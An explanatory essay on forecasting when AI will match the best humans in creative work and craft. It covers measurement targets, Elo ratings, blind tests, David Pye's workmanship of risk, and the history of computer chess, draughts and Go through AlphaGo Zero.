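# Forecasting when AI will match the best humans in creative work and physical craft

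## What it means to match the best humans, and how progress towards it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have overtaken the best human players of several games. A computer first won a match against a reigning world chess champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs had passed the best players of the board game Go. In writing, pictures and music, AI work compares well with that of skilled people on some tests and falls short on others. Machines are much further from the best humans in skilled handwork such as carpentry, carving, instrument making and surgery. When they might catch up in handwork depends on what level counts as a match and what test would show it, and forecasts often leave both vague.

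### Five targets

An AI system might match an average person at a skill, a typical professional, or the best practitioner alive. It might also do so reliably rather than occasionally, or more cheaply than a human. A system can reach these five targets many years apart and in any order.

The average person is an unclear standard because the average depends on who is included. In chess, where ratings measure playing strength, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the average player a rating of 1500, while World Chess, a commercial site, puts the average on the big online platforms at 800 to 1000. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would rate an AI system by the percentage of people it outscores in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary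 education. This method makes sense for the general mental abilities it is meant to measure, such as memory and attention, but it would set a very low bar for violin making. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred has ever made a violin, so a system at the 99th percentile of such a sample could still be a novice.

An earlier Google DeepMind scale, the Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), compares AI systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. According to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everybody. The paper lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat world champions at chess and Go, as virtuosos.

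Top human performance, meaning the level of the best living practitioners, is harder to measure than any percentile. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test that requires a system to equal the highest score in the human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The maximum depends on one person, and another sample would have a different person at the top.

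Reliability is a separate demand. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of comparisons between AI and human experts, cite an analysis of the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI system completes with a stated probability. Raising that probability from 50% to 80% makes the horizon roughly four times shorter. Errors can accumulate in handwork too. Suppose a chair needs fifty cuts and a machine makes each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the machine cannot repair them, it finishes a chair without a bad cut with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. At 99.9% per cut the figure is about 0.95. (Human makers also cut badly sometimes, but a good one can often rescue the piece.)

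Progress is also measured by cost. According to Margondai and colleagues, the popular claim that AI models do professional tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply covers only the time and money needed to run the model. It omits the human work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the larger project. AI can also become cheap long before its work is good, just as a factory chair sells for less than a joiner's chair without matching its quality.

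Expert surveys differ in which of these targets they use. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers to forecast milestones by giving dates or probabilities for AI first achieving a named task. These tasks included outperforming human novices at Atari video games, professional game testers at the same games, and the best human players at Angry Birds. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked about the level of a "typical human". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked when machines would accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", which combines quality with price and does not specify which workers. The aggregate forecast was about seventy years later when the question concerned occupations instead of tasks. Any forecast about master carpenters that uses a date from these surveys should quote the exact wording of the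 question.

### The human range and the time to cross it

The human performance range is the span, on one scale, from a human beginner to the best human. In chess, AI Impacts puts it at roughly 800 to 2882 rating points, where 2882 is the highest rating any human had reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) describes the range in Go as running from 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, to at least 9 dan professional. Crossing time is the number of years AI takes to get from the bottom of the range to the top.

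Crossing time, the number of years AI takes to pass through the range of human skill, depends heavily on the starting point. AI Impacts gives chess a crossing time of about 49 years, from a program at beginner level in 1957 to one with a higher rating than any human in 2006. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts in 1984, with a leading chess computer rated 1631, and finds a program above human level by 2005, 21 years later. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* notes that several grandmasters, holders of the game's highest title, had lost games to programs by 1989, eight years before a machine beat the world champion. All three figures are defensible, but they also depend on the end point, since winning one match against the champion in 1997 did not prove that the machine was the stronger player overall.

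This helps explain why recent AI progress is often described as much faster than progress in chess. Margondai and colleagues find that systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When researchers built it in late 2023, the best model scored 39% and experts with PhDs scored 65%. Models passed the experts within roughly a year. But these periods are measured from the test's publication, so they leave out the decades in which no machine could make sense of the questions.

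AI Impacts' figures for how long AI took to progress in different skills can't be averaged into a general speed of AI, because they cover different ranges of ability. It lists over thirty years for Go, from beginner to superhuman play. It lists about twenty for the video game StarCraft, ending at a high professional level, and three for sorting photographs into categories, covering only the range from an untrained person to a trained one.

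For handwork, the bottom of the human range matters most. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an older survey, tried to split crossing times into stages but often could not, because for some skills researchers had tested programs only against experts. Its entry for human-like dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects and tools with fine control of position and force, lists a first attempt before 1972 and no date for reaching even beginner level. The survey predates the current generation of robots, but a forecaster who applies the eight years from chess to carpentry still assumes that robots already work as well as professional carpenters.

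### Ratings, blind tests, juries and sales

Chess has an unusually good measure of skill. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number computed from wins and losses. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score in a game between them is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win scores 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Take a player with a 200-point lead. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives an expected score of about 0.76. A 400-point lead gives about 0.91.

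The formula also shows how far a very good player can be from the best. World Chess estimates that a rating of 2000 puts someone above roughly 95% of rated players. If the ratings are comparable, that person would score on average about six points in a thousand games against an opponent at the human record of 2882.

The calculation uses only the difference between two ratings, so the scale has no top, and machines' ratings can keep rising after they have passed every human's. A rating is also meaningful only within a pool of players who have played each other or have opponents in common. If the pool includes the best humans, we can count how many are still rated above the best machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that only around 200 active users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, still had a higher rating than the best AI systems.

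Works such as carved panels cannot compete directly, but judges can compare them in a blind preference test, choosing between human and AI work without being told which is which. Enough of these choices can produce an Elo-style rating, which then depends on the judges' taste. Margondai and colleagues discuss a large example from office work, OpenAI's GDPval. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results blind. They rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the tasks.

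A win rate near 50% means that an AI system is about level with the people whose work is in the sample. If they are ordinary professionals, matching the best requires a much higher win rate against them. For example, if the top practitioners of a craft stood 400 Elo points above typical ones, they would win about 91% of comparisons with them, and an AI system as good as the top practitioners would have to do the same. Win rates also depend on the judges. Graders in GDPval agreed with one another only to a limited degree, and random disagreement pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes the best practitioners look closer to good ones than they are.

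In a discrimination test, judges try to tell which works were made by humans and which by an AI. One milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues is a song that listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an early case from 2017, AICAN, a program whose pictures people in experiments could not tell from human art. Passing such a test shows that a system can imitate human work, but it is little evidence of quality, because a dull picture can pass for a dull human one. A system could also fail because its work is too good, as a chess program might be identified because it never blunders. Small experiments also make the test easier to pass. If judges can tell the difference 60% of the time, an experiment with twenty judgements has only about a one in eight chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level.

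Expert juries notice faults that other people miss, such as a joint held by glue rather than by its fit, but a prize ranks only those who entered. Juries work best when nobody has seen the problems before and there is an agreed way of marking. Margondai and colleagues recount that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points on new problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which officials certified as gold-medal standard. Art has no comparable marking scheme. Burnell and colleagues observe that judgements of creative quality are highly subjective, especially when the work has entirely novel features, so a jury may be least dependable on the most original entries.

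Commercial success is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence for being the best, although it does show that someone was willing to pay. *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a 2018 picture made with a neural network, sold at auction for $432,500. We can't tell from the price how much the buyer paid for the picture itself and how much for the novelty of its origin. The network also didn't work alone. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that with networks of this kind, people select the training data, design and train the network, and process the output. Steady sales over years would be better evidence than one auction, but only of demand, since many products outsell the best of their kind by being cheap and good enough.

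### Workmanship of risk and workmanship of certainty

David Pye's *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968) gives a useful account of what a machine would have to match in a craftsman. Pye, a professor of furniture design at the Royal College of Art in London, divided workmanship into two kinds by what determines the quality of the result. In the workmanship of risk, such as writing with a pen, quality depends on the judgement, dexterity and care that the maker exercises throughout the work. In the workmanship of certainty, such as printing with a press, the quality is settled before production starts.

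Klein's *The Risk is to the Object Itself* explains to readers of a woodworking magazine that the risk is to the object, not the maker's fingers. An unguided tool can spoil a piece when attention drifts or the grain of the wood suddenly changes. Jigs and fences, which hold a tool to a fixed path, remove some of that risk, so most work lies between fully unguided and fully predetermined. Pye's own example was the typewriter, on which a typist can ruin a page in many ways but can't turn an N into a U. Klein's *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job* quotes the question Pye used to place a given job on this range: "Is the result predetermined and unalterable once production begins?"

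A computer-controlled router can cut the same carved panel a thousand times without a flaw, and its panels might well beat a carver's in a blind preference test. But people chose the design, selected uniform boards, worked out the cutting path and set the clamps beforehand. If the next board has a knot where the carved face's nose should be, the router cuts straight through it, whereas a carver would shift the design, change tools or turn the board round. The quality of the router's panels therefore doesn't show that it has a carver's skill. Its cutting file holds the design, which Pye, quoted in Eye magazine (2017), distinguished from workmanship. He defined design as what words and drawings can convey, for practical purposes, and workmanship as what they can't.

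Machines can take most of a craft's market without matching the craftsman's skill, because a customer who wants a panel often has no reason to care how it was made. Mechanised production did this to many trades long before AI, so a fall in the number of working carvers would be poor evidence that a machine can carve as well as the best of them. Pye did not expect the workmanship of risk to return to quantity production, but he thought handmade things would survive because people want individuality in their possessions.

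Pye's definition of the workmanship of risk, reproduced in Rowden's *The Art of Workmanship*, covers work with "any kind of technique or apparatus", so it isn't limited to humans or hand tools. A robot that watched the grain and altered its cut as it went would be doing this kind of work, whether or not one would say it took care. To test whether it matched the best carvers, one would give it and them the same drawings, unfamiliar boards and time, repeat this over many pieces with nobody adjusting the robot in between, and have other carvers judge the results blind.

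## Chess and draughts, 1950 to 2007

### Two early forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

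Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes long extracts which show that the evidence was thin. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One program could prove theorems, one machine played a fair game of draughts, and several others could play basic chess. A computer at the University of Illinois had composed counterpoint that one competent judge found interesting. Simon and Newell were relying mostly on a theory. They believed that researchers had begun to understand how people solve problems that have no fixed procedure, and that programmers could now give computers the same intuition and ability to learn.

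The prediction that a program would be chess champion by 1967 was thirty years early. A beginner-level program in 1957, rated about 800, would have had to gain about 200 Elo points a year to meet it, but programs gained about 50. In *Computers and chess masters* (2024), Bilalić, Graf and Vaci attribute the miss to weak hardware and the complexity of the game.

People who played chess well were quicker to doubt such forecasts. A colleague of Simon's, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled laughing at the prediction because "I knew too much about chess". At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish champion, won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford. McCarthy then told him that a program would beat him within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts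 that McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. Levy says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year at the time. Later takers, and a larger stake from Michie, brought the total to £1,250.

Levy had recently beaten one of the better programs easily, and he thought McCarthy underestimated how complex chess was. He won the bet in 1978, beating Northwestern University's Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½ in Toronto. He played quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He lost one game, in which he deliberately tried sharp tactics instead. McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. He wrote that he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and was sorry that the real progress had come from "brute force", meaning examining huge numbers of positions with little understanding of chess.

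Levy's longer forecast did worse. In 1973, in a passage reproduced by the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he speculated that no program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before the turn of the century. He added that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989, twenty-one years after McCarthy predicted that a program would do so within ten. By summer 1990, Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters.

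### How the programs chose a move

The successful programs followed a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains it clearly. The program generates its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and so on to a chosen depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). An evaluation function then scores the position at the end of each line, usually in units of a pawn, with higher scores better for the machine.

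The program then works backwards by a rule called minimax. Where the machine is to move, a position is worth the highest score among the positions that can follow it. Where the opponent is to move, it is worth the lowest, since a sensible opponent will choose the reply that hurts the machine most. Here is a search of two plies, with three moves for the machine and three replies to each:

| Machine's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Value of the move |
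|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 6, 7 | 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 5 | 4 |

Move B offers the highest single score, 7, but the opponent would never allow it. The machine plays C, which guarantees at least 4.

Plain minimax scores all nine final positions. Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer by scoring fewer. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program skips B's other replies. It still has to check all three replies to C, which makes seven positions. If it had started with C, it could have dropped A and B after one reply each and scored only five positions.

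The saving therefore depends on trying good moves first. With b moves in each position, a search of d plies and perfect ordering, the number of final positions to score is

N = b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. For the small tree, b = 3 and d = 2, so N = 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. In a deep search each extra ply multiplies the work by about √b, on average, where plain minimax multiplies it by b. A typical chess position has about 38 moves, and √38 is a little over 6. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, an article by Deep Thought's builders, give the same figures: 38 times as many positions per ply without pruning and six times with it. A program can thus search roughly twice as deep in the same time. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing.

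The programs' chess knowledge was in their evaluation functions. Deep Thought's had about 120 adjustable parameters for features such as the value of each piece, its mobility and the arrangement of pawns. The team tuned most of them automatically by comparing the moves the program rated highest with the moves strong players had chosen in 900 games.

A program that searches to a fixed depth can blunder when the search stops halfway through an exchange of pieces. It may count a captured knight as a gain even though the opponent can recapture on the next move. Programmers dealt with this by following captures beyond the normal limit until the position settled, a method called quiescence search. According to Hsu, an early measurement showed that it improved play as much as searching four plies deeper, while requiring the program to examine only two to four times as many positions. Better search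 methods therefore contributed to progress alongside faster hardware, even in the period of "brute force".

### The rating trend

During the 1970s programmers noticed that playing strength rose almost linearly with search depth. Hsu and colleagues put the gain at about 200 rating points per ply. Each extra ply requires searching about six times as many positions, so a program gained about 200 points every time its speed rose sixfold, or 77 points per doubling. Exponential growth in computer speed therefore produced steady growth in ratings.

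The roboticist Hans Moravec's data allow a rough check of the figure of 200 points per ply over four decades. The caption in Moravec (1998), *Figure from ROBOT*, gives computer chess ratings of 800 in 1956 and over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold. If each extra ply requires exploring six times as many sequences, that growth allows about nine more plies. At 200 points each, they would add 1,800 points, close to the actual rise of about 1,900. The close match is partly a coincidence, because better evaluation and quiescence search also added strength. The makers of Belle, a chess machine at Bell Laboratories, also played versions that searched to different depths against each other and found that the gain per ply shrank above a rating of about 2000.

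The main ratings, decade by decade, are these:

| Year | Program or machine | Rating | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | retrospective estimate | AI Impacts, from Moravec |
| 1967 | MacHack VI | 1239 to 1400 | US | see below |
| 1979 | Northwestern's Chess 4 series | 2000 | US | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | US | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | US | Hsu and colleagues |
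| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish list | AI Impacts |
| 2020 | best program | 3558 | Swedish list | AI Impacts |

Several of these ratings are uncertain. AI Impacts could not find a source for Moravec's figure of 800, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. *MacHack Attack* reports a provisional rating of 1239 for MacHack VI, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after its first tournament in January 1967, while the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400. The ratings also use different scales. Levy estimated that US ratings ran about 150 points above international ones, and the Swedish list is based on games between programs on standard hardware.

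AI Impacts' crossing time of 49 years runs from the first row of the table to the sixth, where Rybka's rating of 2902 passed Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the highest any human had reached. AI Impacts counts about 11 more years to the best performance recorded when it wrote, but its text gives at least 14, which fits the 2020 figure better. It estimates that programs took roughly no time to go from playing a complete game to beginner level, though it doubts the sources for this.

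A straight line through the ratings of early chess programs would have predicted the 1997 result to within about a year. Kasparov's 2851 corresponds to about 3000 on the US scale, if Levy's 150-point difference holds at the top. A line from 800 in 1957 through 2000 in 1979 climbs 55 points a year and reaches 3000 in 1997. Replacing the 1979 rating with either Belle's 2200 in 1983 or Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990 gives 1998. A forecaster in the 1970s would have used Bobby Fischer's peak of 2785 as the target instead, which makes the first date about a year earlier. The first line also reaches Levy's own level, about 2510 on the US scale, in 1988, a year before he lost.

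A straight-line forecast would have been far more accurate than Simon's theory of thought or Levy's feel for the game, but it would have looked much less certain at the time. In 1967 it would have given 1994 using one of MacHack's ratings and 2007 using the other. In 1978 Levy's 70% score against Chess 4.7 implied a rating of about 2360 for the program, and a line through that point reaches 3000 in 1987. Five games are too few to establish a rating, though, and Levy thought the program was weaker than the score suggested. The forecaster would also have had to trust that computers would keep getting faster for another twenty years, and that the added speed would keep raising the programs' ratings.

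The choice of machine also matters. The line above follows the strongest machines, some of which were supercomputers or were built specially for chess. The leading home chess computer of 1984, rated 1631, was roughly eight to ten years behind Belle on this trend. This gap between the strongest machines and ordinary ones largely explains why one machine beat the champion in 1997 but ordinary programs passed the highest human rating only in 2006.

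Progress was just as steady on cheaper machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best rating on the Swedish list rose at a nearly constant rate from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of normal progress and coincided with a new version of Rybka and faster test computers. Progress did not slow as programs approached human level or speed up after they passed it. From 2006 to 2020, the top rating rose by about 47 points a year.

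### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Expert opinion in the 1980s was much less steady than the ratings. In 1984 a conference panel could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov, by then world champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. By November 1989 only the hundred or so strongest players could still expect to beat the best machines, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, although Kasparov had just won both games of a match against Deep Thought.

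After that, enthusiasts' predictions were again too early, but by years instead of decades. Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's makers, considered the goal "in sight" in Thompson (1990), *Preface*, written for a book on computer chess. The book's editors thought Kasparov might hold out for a few more years. Hsu and colleagues, three of whom had moved to IBM, planned a machine for 1992 that would search a billion positions a second, over a thousand times as many as Deep Thought. They thought the extra speed alone might make it stronger than any human player in history.

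The machine, Deep Blue, first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996, four years late. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. Hsu concluded that speed hadn't been enough. Kasparov had found the gaps in the machine's chess knowledge during the match, and Deep Blue couldn't learn about him in a comparable way. For the rematch, the team gave adjustable chess knowledge priority over speed and put as much of it as possible onto a new chip. The team also changed the weights of the evaluation function between games. The 1997 machine used 480 of these chips and sustained a search speed of about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the speed planned in 1990. It normally searched about 12 plies ahead, and up to 40 in lines where one side had few sensible replies.

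Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ on 11 May 1997. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes the machine as the first computer system to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament controls. That claim is accurate but fairly narrow. Six games are also a small sample. If two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, and a player rated 100 points lower than the opponent still wins about one such match in ten. The later ratings are much better evidence that machines had become stronger than people. So are leading players' admissions that they could no longer beat the best programs on ordinary PCs. Bilalić and colleagues date these admissions to the early 2000s.

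Kasparov said he had sometimes seen deep intelligence and creativity in the machine's moves, and suggested that human players had intervened in the second game. Other critics objected that the machine played so little like a human. Bilalić and colleagues describe Deep Blue's search as a distinctly non-human strategy, and the American Physical Society contrasts its 200 million positions a second with about three for Kasparov. That difference is hard to reconcile with IBM's claim that the match heralded machines that could "simulate human thinking". Seven years before the match, Hsu and colleagues wrote that people might conclude from a machine's success either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not require it. The 1997 result is consistent with either conclusion. It does show that a machine can equal the best humans at a skill without working as they do, so a forecast based on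 how hard the human method is to copy can give a date that is decades too late.

### Draughts

Draughts (checkers in America) is a simpler game than chess, and machines eventually did more than beat people at it. Jonathan Schaeffer, an editor of the book that Thompson introduced, began the program Chinook at the University of Alberta in 1989. Its main opponent was Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician who had lost only a handful of serious games since 1950. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In 1994 they drew six games before illness forced him to withdraw, and Chinook took the title. He died the next year, so nobody found out which was stronger.

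In 2007 Schaeffer's group announced a proof that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The group had computed the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, and then searched forward from the opening until enough lines of play reached those positions to settle the result. Chess has far too many positions to be solved this way, and chess programs could still improve long after they had overtaken the best humans.

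## Go, poker and StarCraft, 1997 to 2019

### Why the chess method failed in Go

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, Go was the best-known board game at which people still beat computers easily. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but Shannon's design of searching ahead and scoring the positions reached produced only weak Go programs.

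Go is harder to search than chess partly because it has more legal moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^124 sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. With good alpha-beta pruning, searching one ply (one player's move) deeper multiplies the work by about √250, or 16, in Go, compared with 6 in chess. The computation Deep Blue used to search 12 plies ahead in chess would therefore reach about 8 in Go.

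An eight-ply search would still be useful if the program could judge who was ahead at the end of it. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) calls this judgment the bigger problem. Chess programs could rely largely on the values of the pieces, but a single Go stone is worth little. The score depends on which groups of stones will survive, and that may not become clear for many moves. The American Go Association quotes a *New Yorker* report that even people often can't tell whether a group is surrounding or being surrounded.

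Programmers therefore tried to write down what good players know. According to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, counted over 50 major components that a strong program needed, and the weakest of them limited its play. The best programs were claimed to play at 3 kyu, a middling amateur level, but most experts rated them weaker, at about 8 kyu. Tournament organisers restricted entrants to a single commercially available processor, so a Go machine like Deep Blue could not have competed.

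### From a hundred years to ten

In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a New York Times writer that a computer might not beat humans at Go for a hundred years, or even longer. He said a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. In a 2016 article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, the writer called this the prevailing wisdom of the time. In 2001 Schaeffer estimated that a Go program of world championship standard was "many decades" away. He also expected world-class play at shogi, or Japanese chess, to take a few decades, but by 2014 he and his co-authors rated the best shogi programs at the level of strong professionals.

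Simon and McCarthy had expected machines to win at chess sooner than they did. Hut and Schaeffer overestimated how long Go would take, largely because they judged future progress by programs whose methods weren't working. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, suggested that machines would win at Go in about ten years, which was right to within a year. But he wrongly expected the winning program to use alpha-beta search, and thought that Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling, "won't play a significant role".

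Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a win over a professional had been thought at least a decade away, citing three works. Two date from 2000 and 2002, around the time Schaeffer expected a wait of many decades. The third is a 2014 Wired article by Alan Levinovitz, which a blog post, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), reproduces at length. Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought that might be too optimistic.

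The paper cites only two pieces of recent support for the famous ten-year forecast: one reluctant guess and a journalist's doubt about that guess. AlphaGo beat a professional about a year and a half later. Levinovitz also found that almost all programmers expected machines to win eventually, while many Go players weren't sure. In chess, the strong players had been the better judges. One reader of the blog post asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning on Go, then added that the approach wouldn't match the best existing programs.

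### Monte Carlo tree search

The first big improvement came from avoiding the evaluation problem. In 2006 Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a position is by playing random games from it. If random play after move A leads to a win 73% of the time and random play after move B only 54%, A is probably better. Schaeffer and colleagues describe four steps, which a program repeats until its time runs out:

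1. Starting from the current position, follow the branches of the search tree to a position at its edge.
2. Play random legal moves for both sides to the end of the game.
3. Record the win or loss at every position on the path back to the start.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

In the first step, the program has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has hardly tried. At the end, it usually plays the move with the most wins, which is safer than choosing the one with the highest percentage of wins. A move that won seven of ten random games could easily have been lucky, so it is a less reliable choice than one that won 65,000 of 100,000.

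In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, used this method to beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap on a small 9 by 9 board. On the full board, programs reached the level of strong amateurs. Crazy Stone beat a top professional who had given it a four-stone handicap, meaning four free moves at the start. But Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2014 that progress had slowed. They expected programs to equal the best humans "eventually" but gave no date.

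### AlphaGo's networks

DeepMind's researchers kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. They first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with the previous best of 44.4%.

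The researchers then improved a copy of this network through self-play against its own earlier versions. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy won more than 80% of games against the original network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a program at 2 dan amateur level that simulated 100,000 games for each move.

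A value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, supplied the evaluation function that Go programs had always lacked. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and used one position from each. A single estimate from the resulting network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

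### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations for each move. At every position in its tree it followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Here is an invented position with three candidate moves, taking c = 1 and N = 25:

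| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The next simulation follows C, which has the worst average of the three but has been tried only once. Suppose the simulation reaches the edge of the tree at a position that the value network scores at −0.2. AlphaGo also uses a small, fast policy to play one quick game from there to the end, and it loses, which scores −1. It gives the two scores equal weight, for a result of −0.6. The average for C falls to −0.35, its total drops to about −0.01, and the following simulation goes to B. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

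Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human games, than with the stronger one from self-play. They suggest this is because human players consider a wider variety of promising moves. In its first professional match, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. An earlier ChessBase article, *Forget chess*, had judged a "number-crunching brute force solution" to Go far more likely to come first than one that simulated human intuition. AlphaGo did use a huge amount of computation, but much of it was for training before any match.

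### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. But even then, a search finds somewhat better moves than the network proposes alone, because some simulations reach the end of a game and get a true result.

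The program played against itself, searching before every move. Training then adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates of who would win came closer to the actual results. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. A new version replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them.

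After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves but lost to the self-taught program, so copying experts closely was not the best way to play well. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a simple kind of capture that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

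### Results and crossing time

These are the main results. The Elo ratings come from the AlphaGo Zero paper and apply only within its own pool of programs:

| Date | Version | Opponent | Score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 | 3,739 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | leading professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,858 |
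| May 2017 | a version of Master | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | not given |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 5,185 |

The program's 60 straight online wins are the best evidence that it had become stronger than any human. A player who wins 95% of the time has less than a one in twenty chance of winning 60 games in a row. But a program that is the best on average can still be beaten. Researchers later trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and those opponents usually won, using strategies that fail against ordinary amateurs.

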